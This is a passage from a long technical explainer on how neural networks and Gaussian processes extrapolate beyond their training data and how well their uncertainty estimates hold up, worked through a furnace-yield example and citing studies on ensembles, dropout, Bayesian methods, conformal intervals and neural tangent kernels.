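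If the engineer measures temperature from 160 °C, the two trials are at −0.5 and +0.5 steps, with outcomes −1 and +1. They meet the condition for exact recovery, so the idealised network learns the line through them. In the original coding, this line is 2x − 1, which we used earlier as a prior mean. It predicts 5 at x = 3 and 9 at x = 5, or yields of 100 percent at 210 °C and 140 percent at 250 °C. The zero-mean GP with noise predicted 0.31 and 0.00 at the same two points.

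Jin and Montúfar (2020) provide separate support for the line in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*. They show that training a wide network with one input and one hidden layer comes close to the function that fits the data while bending as little as possible relative to the network's starting function. With one kind of random start, this is the natural cubic spline, a smooth curve that is straight beyond the outermost data points. Through two points, it is a straight line.

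In this example, the line stands in for the outermost piece of a trained network, whose actual slope may not be 2. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that the result can differ drastically depending on how the network is parameterised, normalised or initialised. Some networks behave like the spline, while in others the kinks gather at the data points. One of the two small networks described earlier has a kink at 170 °C and predicts 60 percent at every higher temperature, which is also a straight line. Weight decay would usually flatten the slope.

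### How the activation function sets the tail

ReLU is only one choice of activation function, the function that each unit applies to its input. Another is tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and +1. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a tanh network's output approaches a constant as the input moves farther out in any direction.

The data don't determine that constant. For the furnace, a network with a single tanh unit,

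f(x) = A tanh(b(x − ½))

fits both trials exactly whenever A = 1/tanh(b/2). With b = 1, the predicted yield levels off at about 72 percent, and with b = ½ it levels off at about 91 percent. The plateau can also be far above any observed outcome. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid units, which have a similar S shape, on x² between −3 and 3. The largest outcome in that range is 9, but the network's predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

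GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in large language models, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. Each unit's output therefore rises without limit on one side and goes to zero on the other. A network of these units can still rise on both sides, because units with positive input weights rise to the right and units with negative ones rise to the left. Rocha and colleagues measured this in 2026, again with x². In a network of 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, and the slopes far out were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 the network predicted about 1,100, when the true value was 40,000. Of 15 networks with different widths and random starts, 14 diverged on both sides. In the exception, every unit ended up with a positive input weight, so the network levelled off on the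 left.

Some activation functions produce predictions that curve beyond the data, but they are hard to use well. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with units that square their input could continue a quadratic, but four-layer ones could not, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial. Wu and colleagues show that networks that multiply the outputs of their layers together can also extrapolate as higher-degree polynomials.

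Ziyin and colleagues proposed the Snake activation, x + sin²(ax)/a, for periodic data, and it continued a sine wave in their tests. But Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) found in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* that networks with this activation consistently failed to continue periodic signals. Training often raised the frequency a until each unit was almost a straight line with small ripples, and the networks used these units to fit the training points. Choosing an activation function is therefore a little like choosing a trend for a GP, but it gives the user much less control.

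### When the trend is the better guess

Many real relationships keep the same direction over a fairly wide range. More fertiliser usually raises a crop's yield up to some point, and a larger dose of a drug usually has a larger effect until the effect saturates. So if an outcome is rising at the last trial, it is more likely to keep rising just beyond it than to turn back towards the table's average.

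Calculus supports continuing the trend a short distance beyond the data. If the network continues in a straight line with the right value and slope at the edge, and the true function's second derivative is at most c in size, then the error at a distance h is at most ch²/2. This bound quadruples when the distance doubles.

Suppose, for example, that the furnace's yield rises to 70 percent at 180 °C and then stays there.

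| Temperature | True yield | Straight line | Zero-mean GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 70 percent | 70 percent | 64 percent |
| 190 °C | 70 percent | 80 percent | 62 percent |
| 210 °C | 70 percent | 100 percent | 53 percent |
| 250 °C | 70 percent | 140 percent | 50 percent |

The line is more accurate than the GP's mean at 180 °C, slightly less accurate at 190 °C and far less accurate after that. But it correctly predicts at all four temperatures that the yield would beat the 60 percent reached at 170 °C, while the GP's mean predicts this only at the first two. If the yield instead peaked at 180 °C and fell to 40 percent by 210 °C, the line would be wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size. The argument for the network therefore depends on knowing that the outcome is unlikely to reverse direction soon.

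Some methods make this assumption explicit. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) cite engression, which assumes that the relation always rises or always falls and that noise is added to the input before the function is applied, as in y = g(x + η). Some outcomes measured near the edge of the data then come from noisy inputs slightly beyond it, so they carry a little information about the function there.

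A trend is least useful when the process changes. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained models on one side of a physical transition and tested them on the other, in five systems that included a magnet and a superconductor. The networks did not recover the new structure in any of them. Polynomials and GPs with composite kernels did, and they had lower errors than a standard network in four of the five. The fifth system was a fluid heated from below. Before convection starts, the temperature in this fluid falls in a straight line with height, and stronger heating does not change that profile. The standard network missed the start of convection but still had the lowest error of any method, so a model with a low average error can still be unsuitable for a decision that depends on whether convection starts.

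### Changing the inputs or the outcome

A straight line is more useful if the user first transforms the data so that the relation is nearly straight. To keep the furnace's predicted yields below 100 percent, the engineer can predict the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), instead of the yield p. The odds rise from 2/3 at 150 °C to 3/2 at 170 °C, a factor of 2.25. A straight line in the log odds multiplies the odds by 2.25 for every further 20 °C, which gives a yield of 88 percent at 210 °C and 97 percent at 250 °C.

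Transforming an input can greatly reduce a network's error beyond the data. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on one period of a sine wave and tested it on the next. Its average absolute error was 156 percent of the average size of the true values. When they replaced x with the two inputs sin x and cos x, the error fell to 0.3 percent. The new inputs take the same values in every period, so the network no longer had to extrapolate. But the engineer would have to know the period in advance.

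Their test on planets is closer to ordinary tabular work. They predicted a planet's orbital period from its distance to its star and the star's mass, training on 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance and testing on 481 that orbit further out. The logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the distance and the mass, by Kepler's third law.

| Inputs | Model | Error on the outer planets |
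|---|---|---|
| Distance and mass | Neural network | 79.0 percent |
| Logarithms of both | Neural network | 60.9 percent |
| Logarithms of both | Linear regression | 3.8 percent |

The transformation helped the network a little, but it helped linear regression far more. All three models had errors of about 4 to 7 percent on planets within the training range, so those errors gave little indication of how differently the models would perform beyond it. When an expert knows a transformation that makes the relation linear, fitting a line is probably better than fitting a network.

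Holding out the trials nearest the edge, as Cho recommends, also helps choose between transformations. Aguilar and colleagues tried this 300 times with the sine wave, and it selected the sine and cosine inputs every time. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out rows from inside the training range, selected them 81 percent of the time and otherwise selected a polynomial.

The right inputs can also help a network predict beyond its training data. Xu and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which represents each object and each pair of objects, to predict the motion of three simulated stars under gravity. The stars were always at least 30 metres apart in training and 1 to 20 metres apart in one test. The network failed with the usual inputs but succeeded when each pair also came with the other star's mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. That is the formula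 for gravitational acceleration without its constant, so the researchers had supplied most of the law themselves.

### Learning which inputs matter

Defenders also point out that a network can learn which inputs matter. If humidity has no effect on the yield, training can reduce its influence, so that an unusually humid day barely changes the prediction. A GP with one length-scale for all columns would treat a run on that day as far from the trials and return towards its default, though a separate length-scale for each column can avoid this. The argument also fits poorly with the theorem on straight-line extrapolation, because in the infinitely wide limit the network's kernel stays fixed during training and cannot adapt to the relevant inputs.

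It may be impossible to tell from a small table which input matters. Suppose the three trials described earlier, from 150 °C for one hour to 170 °C for three, gave yields of 40, 50 and 60 percent. Temperature and duration rise together, so either could have raised the yield. A linear model that starts with zero weights and uses standardised columns would attribute half of the increase to each. It would predict a yield of 50 percent for one hour at 170 °C, but the true yield would be 60 percent if only temperature mattered. Xu and colleagues suggest that such correlations harm extrapolation because some combinations of inputs are missing from the table, so the data do not cover every direction.

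### What universal approximation guarantees

A common argument is that networks must be able to extrapolate because they are universal approximators. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) states the theorem precisely. For any continuous function f on a compact set K, which means a closed and bounded region of the input space, and for any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network g such that

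sup |f(x) − g(x)| < ε, over all x in K

The supremum is the largest gap between the two functions anywhere in K. The theorem guarantees nothing outside K. Adding layers or units does not change this, because the network's outermost pieces still extend indefinitely.

K can be large enough to include 210 °C, so some network does come close to the furnace's real yield curve from 150 to 250 °C. But the theorem also guarantees a network close to any other continuous curve through the same two trials, including one that falls to 10 percent at 210 °C. It does not determine which of these networks gradient descent will find from two rows of data. Polynomials and common kernel methods are universal approximators too, as Wei and colleagues note, so the property is no reason to prefer networks.

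More data inside the training range helps less than one might expect. Aguilar and colleagues consider two possible true curves whose typical gap within the training range is δ, when the noise has standard deviation σ and the table has n rows. For at least one of the two curves, any method that uses only this table identifies the right one with a probability of at most

Φ(√n δ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 50 rows and a gap one tenth as large as σ, the limit is 64 percent, not much better than tossing a coin. Meanwhile the two curves can differ by any amount at 210 °C. The limit applies to cross-validation as well, and to GPs as much as to networks.

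### Networks that drift towards the average

Some networks do not continue the trend. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of image and text networks often moved towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For squared error, that prediction is the average training outcome. A GP also returns to this average if the user has subtracted it from the outcomes.

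The finding held across eight datasets, three loss functions and two families of architecture. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could separate them, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the constant.

The explanation is that after training, each layer's weights respond strongly to a small set of directions that the training inputs tend to occupy. An unfamiliar image's features align poorly with these directions, so the weights shrink them, and later layers shrink them again. Eventually little of the input is left, and most of the output comes from the biases, which are constants that the layers add. Kang and colleagues calculated the output that the biases alone would produce and found that it was close to the best constant.

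There were exceptions. Images designed to fool a classifier produced larger features than ordinary images did, and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces gave higher ages when speckled noise was added to the photographs, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

This mechanism need not apply to a table with few columns. A noisy photograph is unfamiliar because its thousands of pixels form an unusual combination, even though each pixel is within its normal range. The mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues also uses inputs of bounded size. The furnace has only one input, and raising it from 170 to 210 °C does not change its direction. The weights that responded at 170 °C still respond, and the features grow instead of shrinking. Rocha and colleagues expect divergence when there are few inputs. They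 limit their claim about divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no layers that rescale the features, such as layer normalisation.

A table with 30 columns is somewhere in between. An unusual combination of ordinary values might move a network's prediction towards the average, while a single extreme value might make the prediction continue along a straight line. The experiments on images and text do not show which effect would dominate. Drift towards the average may also be harder to notice, because an engineer would question a predicted yield of 140 percent, but a prediction of 50 percent looks reasonable even if it barely depends on the input.

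## Whether a neural network can report how little it knows

A plain network might predict a yield of 100 percent at 210 °C without an error bar, so the engineer can't tell this prediction from one that the trials support well. There are several ways to get an interval from a network, but they give very different intervals where the table has no rows.

The simplest way for a network to report its uncertainty is through a second output that predicts the variance. Training then maximises the probability that the predicted bell curves assign to the observed outcomes. On a small table this usually fails, because a flexible network can pass through every training outcome, and the probability then keeps rising as the predicted variance shrinks towards zero. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on samples from five tables.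 With 200 rows or fewer, the networks' 90 percent intervals contained less than 5 percent of the test outcomes. Even a correct variance output would describe only the noise, while the engineer's main problem at 210 °C is not knowing f.

### Ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same table from different random starting weights. Their average is the prediction, and their spread measures epistemic uncertainty. The networks should agree where the trials determine the function and may disagree elsewhere. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes ensembles as one of the most robust methods in practice. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles did best as test data moved away from the training data, but Zhan and colleagues point out that studies of that kind typically used thousands of training rows.

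Beyond the last kink of every member, each ReLU network is a straight line. Suppose they all predict +1 at 170 °C and continue from there with slopes whose standard deviation is s. The ensemble's standard deviation at x is then

s × (x − 1)

The error bar widens with distance at a rate set by how much the slopes differ. The two small furnace networks from the first section have slopes of 2 and 0 beyond 170 °C, so an ensemble of the two would predict 3 at 210 °C with a standard deviation of 2. But training may tend to produce one kind of function. If every member ends up near the straight line through the trials, with s = 0.1, the ensemble predicts 5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A true yield that levelled off at 70 percent would then be 15 standard deviations below the prediction.

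*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers engineering simulations, explains that ensemble disagreement is measured without comparing new inputs to the training inputs. Strongly correlated members therefore give narrow error bars even when they are all wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a case in which the members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and their predictions still agreed when the inputs shifted and the errors grew. Graph networks are not tabular models, so this result shows that the problem can occur but not how often it would on a small table.

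One remedy is a repulsive ensemble, which adds a penalty during training when members give similar outputs. But the penalty compares their outputs on batches of training rows, so it doesn't directly make their predictions differ at 210 °C.

Another remedy is to give each ensemble member a fixed random function g and train a network f so that f + g fits the table. f cancels g at the trials but may fail to elsewhere, and where it fails, the members disagree. The choice of g matters a great deal. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) compared three ensembles of ten networks on artificial data with gaps between clusters. Uncertainty collapsed in the gaps for both the plain ensemble and the one that used random ReLU networks as g. These random networks were nearly straight lines over the whole range, so an f that cancels g at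 the clusters on both sides of a gap tends to cancel it in the gap too.

The third ensemble used sums of random cosine waves, which approximate draws from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. Its uncertainty grew with distance from the data. The test favoured this ensemble because the true function also came from a GP, and the user still has to set a length-scale.

### Dropout and variational networks

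Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. In Monte Carlo dropout, the user keeps dropout on for prediction, repeats the prediction perhaps 50 times and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. This needs only one trained network, but the width of the error bar can depend on details unrelated to the data.

If the one unit in the furnace network, 2 max(0, x) − 1, is randomly dropped 10 percent of the time, with rescaling to keep the average prediction the same, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.67x. This is zero at 150 °C, 0.67 at 170 °C and 2.0 at 210 °C, even though the engineer has run the furnace once at each of the first two temperatures. Replacing the unit with 100 identical copies, each with a hundredth of the output weight, leaves the function unchanged. But the effects of randomly dropping copies largely average out, and the standard deviation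 at 210 °C falls to 0.2.

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights and updates it on the data, much as a GP updates a distribution over functions. The result is the posterior distribution. Computing it exactly is impractical, so variational inference looks for the closest match in a simpler family of distributions. The usual choice is the mean-field family, which gives every weight its own independent bell curve. Training maximises

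E_q[log p(data | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where q is the approximate distribution and θ are the weights. The first term rewards a good fit on average. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from the prior.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that both methods can be badly overconfident in gaps between clusters of data. Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer, fixed first-layer weights and independent output weights wᵢ. Its variance is

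Var f(x) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

where b is the output constant and aᵢ(x) is the input to unit i, which changes in a straight line with x. Each squared term is flat and then curves upwards, so the sum is convex, and a convex function is never higher between two points than at the higher of the two. This covers dropout as long as the inputs themselves stay on.

A slightly weaker result holds when the first-layer weights are also uncertain, as in a full mean-field network. If two points lie on opposite sides of the origin, and a third point between them is closer to the origin than either, the variance at the third point is at most the sum of the variances at the other two. Suppose the engineer had many runs near 150 and 250 °C but none in between, and set the zero of the temperature input at 200 °C. If the network's standard deviation were 0.1 at both 150 and 250 °C, it could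 be at most about 0.14 at 200 °C, however the furnace behaved there.

This happens because the weights are treated as independent. To be certain at both clusters but uncertain between them, a model needs changes in one weight to be offset by changes in others. Foong and colleagues also proved that networks with a second hidden layer can approximate any continuous variance function on a bounded region, which removes the restriction in theory. But when they trained deeper networks by variational inference, they often found similar overconfidence.

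### Sampling the weights, or measuring the curvature

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws sets of weights from the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, and then accepts or rejects its final position. With enough repetitions, the sampled weights follow the exact posterior. Every step needs gradients over the full table, which takes too long for large datasets but is often practical for a few hundred rows.

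On a table with two clusters, Foong and colleagues found that posterior sampling markedly widened a neural network's error bars in the gap between the clusters, while variational inference and dropout did not. The overconfidence of those two methods therefore came from their approximations, not from the network or its prior. The error bars from sampling were almost identical to those of the GP that such a network becomes when it is infinitely wide.

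Even when computed exactly, a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty depends on the assumptions built into the model. In *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same four data points with different model settings. The uncertainty collapsed when the prior variance of the weights was too small, and adding layers or units made the error bars wider.

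The linearised Laplace approximation is much cheaper. The user trains the network in the usual way and then measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Sharp curvature means that the data determine a combination of weights well. This gives a bell curve over the weights with covariance Σ. Treating the prediction as a linear function of small changes in the weights then gives

Var f(x) = g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x)

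where g(x) lists the derivatives of the prediction with respect to each weight. Σ includes the correlations that mean-field inference leaves out, so the error bars can widen in a gap.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested neural networks' uncertainty estimates on standard regression tables. They sorted each table by one column, held out the middle third of the rows for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every column. On two tables, energy and naval, ordinary and mean-field networks assigned extremely low probabilities to the true outcomes. Linearised Laplace did not fail in this way. On three other tables the ordinary network was competitive, so a gap in one column does not always lead to poor predictions.

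Their Laplace networks used tanh units because ReLU units caused problems with the linearisation. A tanh unit flattens out beyond the data, so in a network with one hidden layer g(x) approaches a constant there. The error bars then level off as a standard GP's do, but at a height that depends on the fitted weights. Later work tried to control directly how the error bars grow away from the data. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) adds a prior that depends on distance and shows Laplace error bars that then grow away from the data. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) defines the approximation over functions instead of weights, and keeps the uncertainty high between clusters.

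### A Bayesian last layer

A still simpler option is to keep most of the trained network fixed and treat only its last layer as uncertain. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features φ(x), which includes a constant 1, and the last layer computes the weighted sum wᵀφ(x). If the weights have independent normal priors with variance τ², this is Bayesian linear regression, and the variance has an exact formula:

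Var f(x) = φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x), with S = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹

Φ has one row of features for each trial, and S is the covariance of the weights after the update. S does not change with x, so if every feature doubles, the variance quadruples and the standard deviation doubles. Beyond the last kink, each ReLU feature is a straight line, so φ(x) = u + xv for two fixed lists of numbers u and v. The variance becomes

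uᵀSu + 2x uᵀSv + x² vᵀSv

Far from the data, the last term dominates and the standard deviation grows in proportion to x. It has no upper limit, unlike the standard deviation of a GP with a stationary kernel. But in a direction where every unit switches off, v is zero and the standard deviation stays constant.

How fast the error bars grow can depend heavily on features that the trials never activated. The last layers of the two small ReLU networks for the furnace show this, with τ² = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. One has the features 1 and max(0, x). The other also has max(0, x − 1), which is zero at both trials. The trials therefore give no information about its weight, which keeps its prior mean of zero and prior variance of 1. As a result, the two networks make the same predictions but have very different error bars. The last column repeats the standard deviations of the zero-mean GP,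 whose predictions stay far lower.

| Temperature | Prediction of both networks | Standard deviation, one unit | Standard deviation, two units | Standard deviation, GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 1.96 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 190 °C | 2.93 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| 210 °C | 4.88 | 0.36 | 2.03 | 0.99 |
| 250 °C | 8.79 | 0.63 | 4.05 | 1.00 |

At 210 °C, the 95 percent interval for the yield is 92 to 106 percent with one unit and 59 to 139 percent with two. Only the wider interval includes a yield of 70 percent. An error bar that grows linearly will therefore become wide far enough from the data, but it may still be narrow at the temperature where the engineer wants to run the furnace.

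### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out rows, works with any model. Suppose the engineer had 40 runs between 150 and 170 °C and held out 19 of them. The half-width of a 95 percent interval is the largest of the 19 errors. If that error is two percentage points, every prediction gets an interval of plus or minus two points. A network that continues the straight line to 210 °C would predict 100 percent, with an interval of 98 to 102 percent.

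The guarantee assumes that the new row and the held-out rows are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint probability. An engineer who picks a temperature outside the table breaks this assumption. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over all new rows, not to coverage at a particular temperature.

### Four methods on one function

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) compares a GP, a network with conformal intervals, a mean-field variational network and a repulsive ensemble on one function of one input. The training inputs came from a limited interval, and the test inputs extended beyond it. The paper checks coverage at a range of stated levels, and whether the errors, each divided by its stated standard deviation, follow a standard normal distribution as they should.

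Within the training interval, all four methods followed the function about equally well, with similar error bars and coverage close to the stated level. Outside it, their predictions and error bars diverged. When the test included points outside the interval, every method's coverage differed clearly from the stated level, and the scaled errors spread out and were no longer bell-shaped.

The same was true of the GP, although Haußmann and colleagues add that a carefully chosen kernel can help with mild extrapolation. One function isn't enough to rank the methods, but it does show that good coverage among the trials is no evidence of good coverage beyond them, for a GP or any of the network methods.

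### Measurements on small tables

Many network methods are overconfident on small tables even when they aren't deliberately made to extrapolate. Zhan and colleagues drew 50 random training samples of each size from one artificial table and four real ones, and tested six methods on fixed sets of other rows. All six used networks with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. One method, SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian), fits a bell curve to the weights the network passes through late in training. The table gives the average coverage, in percent, of stated 90 percent intervals after training on 50 rows.

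| Method | Artificial | Building energy | Concrete strength | Robot arm | Yacht hulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a variance output | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dropout | 68.9 | 80.3 | 51.5 | 40.6 | 63.2 |
| Ensemble | 58.3 | 66.4 | 48.6 | 41.6 | 83.3 |
| Variational | 56.9 | 60.5 | 39.8 | 24.9 | 72.4 |
| SWAG | 89.3 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 87.3 | 91.3 |
| Conformal | 92.8 | 95.4 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 91.0 |

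SWAG and conformal prediction came closest to 90 percent, but their intervals were much wider. On the artificial table, SWAG's intervals were about ten times as wide as the ensemble's, and those from conformal prediction were about three times as wide. SWAG also failed to produce a usable result in 2 to 14 percent of runs at this size.

More training rows did not always improve coverage. On the concrete table, coverage with 500 training rows fell to 38.9 percent for the ensemble and 59.2 percent for the conformal intervals. Correctly computed conformal intervals with 100 held-out rows should not miss that often if the test rows resemble the training rows. The fixed test rows for concrete probably differed from the rest of the table, so this would be a test of a modest shift.

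No network method was best in every case, so an engineer can't just adopt the winner of someone else's benchmark. On a score that rewards narrow intervals in the right place, dropout was almost certainly better than the ensemble on the energy table with 50 training rows and almost certainly worse with 200. On the yacht table, the ensemble was already better with 50 rows.

Coverage also doesn't show whether an error bar is wide for the right reason. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested this with 13 tables that combine real inputs with artificial outcomes. They drew the true functions from known distributions, so they could work out which functions remained plausible after the training rows. For squared error, they define the epistemic uncertainty at an input as

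variance of the plausible functions + (their average − the model's prediction)²

The second term is large when a model is confidently wrong. For example, suppose the plausible furnace curves at 210 °C have a mean of 2.90 and a standard deviation of 1.85, the values given by the GP with an added linear kernel. A network that predicts 5 is 2.10 above that mean, so it should report an uncertainty of √(1.85² + 2.10²), or about 2.8, whereas the ensemble of nearly identical straight lines reported 0.2.

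Most of the 17 methods tested followed the first term more closely than the total, so they missed the errors in their own predictions. The two that came closest overall both have a GP component. One is a network whose last layer is an approximate GP and whose earlier layers are limited in how much they can distort distances between inputs.

Outside the training region, an ensemble of neural networks can estimate its uncertainty better than a GP, even when its predictions are less accurate. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) left out part of a two-column input space and then predicted across it. A zero-mean GP with a squared-exponential kernel had the smallest errors in both versions of the test, but an ensemble of 40 networks assigned higher probability to the true values. In one version, the largest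 errors were not at the points farthest from the training data. The GP's error bar depended only on distance, so the ensemble's spread matched the pattern of errors better, though the ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training region. The full training set had 80,000 noise-free rows, which gave the networks far more information about the function near the border than a small table would.

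## The case that the prior matters more than the type of model

At 210 °C, a ReLU network that continues the line through the two trials predicts a yield of 100 percent, while the GP with a squared-exponential kernel predicts 53 percent. A very wide network is close to a GP with an unusual kernel, so much of this disagreement may come from the prior, meaning the assumptions each model makes about the function before it is fitted to data. If so, the engineer should worry more about those assumptions than about the type of model.

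### Random weights and wide layers

Take a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of N units:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼx)

Suppose we draw every weight at random from a normal distribution with mean zero instead of training the network. The variance is σ_b² for the constant b, 1 for each wⱼ and σ_w²/N for each vⱼ. The output at any x is b plus a sum of many small independent terms, and by the central limit theorem this sum is nearly normal when N is large. The outputs at any finite set of inputs are also nearly jointly normal, and joint normality at every such set defines a GP.

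Radford Neal worked this out in the mid-1990s for networks with one hidden layer. According to *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), the result requires a bounded activation function and output weights with a common variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of hidden units. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) notes that later work extended the result to ReLU, which is unbounded. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cover networks with many layers, and *Tensor Programs I* (2019) covers feedforward and recurrent networks of any architecture.

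Random weights therefore amount to a prior over functions. To update this prior on a table, one can skip the weights and use the ordinary GP formulas, which give the exact answer for an infinitely wide Bayesian network. The formulas need only the kernel, which for this network is

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[max(0, wx) max(0, wx′)]

where E is the average over w. When x = x′, the product is zero for half of the possible values of w, so its average is half of x². The variance before any data arrive is then

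Var f(x) = σ_b² + σ_w²|x|²/2

With several inputs, |x| is the length of the input vector. A squared-exponential kernel has the same variance s² everywhere, whereas this kernel's variance grows with the square of the distance from the origin. If the engineer expresses temperature in units of 20 °C, with zero at 160 °C, and sets σ_b² = 1 and σ_w² = 2, the variance is 1 + x². The prior standard deviation is then 1 at 160 °C, 2.7 at 210 °C and 4.6 at 250 °C.

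With a single input, each function drawn from this prior is two straight lines that meet at the origin. Units with positive wⱼ are active only to the right of the origin and units with negative wⱼ only to the left, so the two slopes are independent. If we assume no noise and update on the furnace trials, now at −0.5 and +0.5, the posterior mean is 2x. This GP predicts 5 at 210 °C and 9 at 250 °C, with standard deviations of 1.33 and 2.67. The predictions match those of the straight line, so changing the kernel was enough to make a GP continue the trend.

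### What gradient descent does to a wide network

Most users train a network by gradient descent instead of updating a distribution over its weights. For a very wide network, the predictions then depend on a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel:

Θ(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ)(∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

The sum runs over all the weights θᵢ. When a training step corrects the error at 170 °C, it also shifts the prediction at 210 °C, and Θ gives the size of that shift. As the layers get wider, each weight changes less to fit the table. In the limit of infinite width, the derivatives, and therefore Θ, keep their starting values throughout training.

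This makes it possible to solve the training process exactly, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. When gradient descent on the squared error has converged, the network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the network at its random start and X is the list of trial inputs. This is the formula for a GP's mean with no noise, with Θ as the kernel and f₀ as the prior mean. Over many random starts f₀ averages zero, so the average prediction is the mean of a zero-mean GP with kernel Θ. For the furnace network, Θ is σ_b² + σ_w²xx′ for two inputs on the same side of the origin and σ_b² otherwise. The average prediction is again 2x, or 100 percent at 210 °C.

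Real networks have finite width, so it matters how close they come to the infinite-width limit on small tables. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary networks with support vector machines that used the networks' tangent kernels, on 90 classification tables from a public repository. The two methods differed in accuracy by less than five percentage points on every table, and the average was 81.0 percent for the networks and 82.0 percent for the kernels.

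A support vector machine with a squared-exponential kernel also averaged 81.0 percent. So two priors that behave in opposite ways far from the data can be almost equally accurate where test rows resemble training rows. But on five tables, all with fewer than 200 rows, the tangent kernel was at least 11 points more accurate than the squared-exponential one.

### One normalisation layer

A small change in a network's architecture can change its kernel enough to replace the straight line with a plateau. One such change is adding layer normalisation, which takes the values that a layer computes for one input, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that if an infinitely wide network has at least one layer normalisation and is trained until convergence, its predictions stay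 bounded even far from the training data.

Their first theorem covers fully connected networks that lack the normalisation and use ReLU or a similar activation function. It shows that, for some finite table, the prediction averaged over random starts grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. The proof uses the fact that the prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each trial. Without normalisation, Θ(x, x′) keeps growing with the size of x whenever x and x′ point in broadly similar directions. If all the training inputs point in similar directions and the outcomes are suitable, these growing terms can't cancel everywhere. Raw furnace temperatures point in similar directions because they are all positive.

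If a network has at least one normalisation layer, anywhere, then for some constant C, Θ(x, x) ≤ C at every input. The normalisation divides by a quantity that grows at the same rate as the layer's values, so the ratio approaches a finite limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Θ(x, x′) is also no larger than C for any pair of inputs. Every term in the weighted sum is therefore bounded, and so is the prediction. The bound is looser when the table has more rows, when the outcomes are larger, or when two training inputs are so alike that the kernel matrix is nearly singular. Ziomek and colleagues extend the result to almost all popular activation functions, including GELU.

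The effect is easiest to see when the normalisation comes directly after the first layer. The kernel then depends on the inputs only through one number, which for a single input is

S(x, x′) = (xx′ + σ_b²) / √((x² + σ_b²)(x′² + σ_b²))

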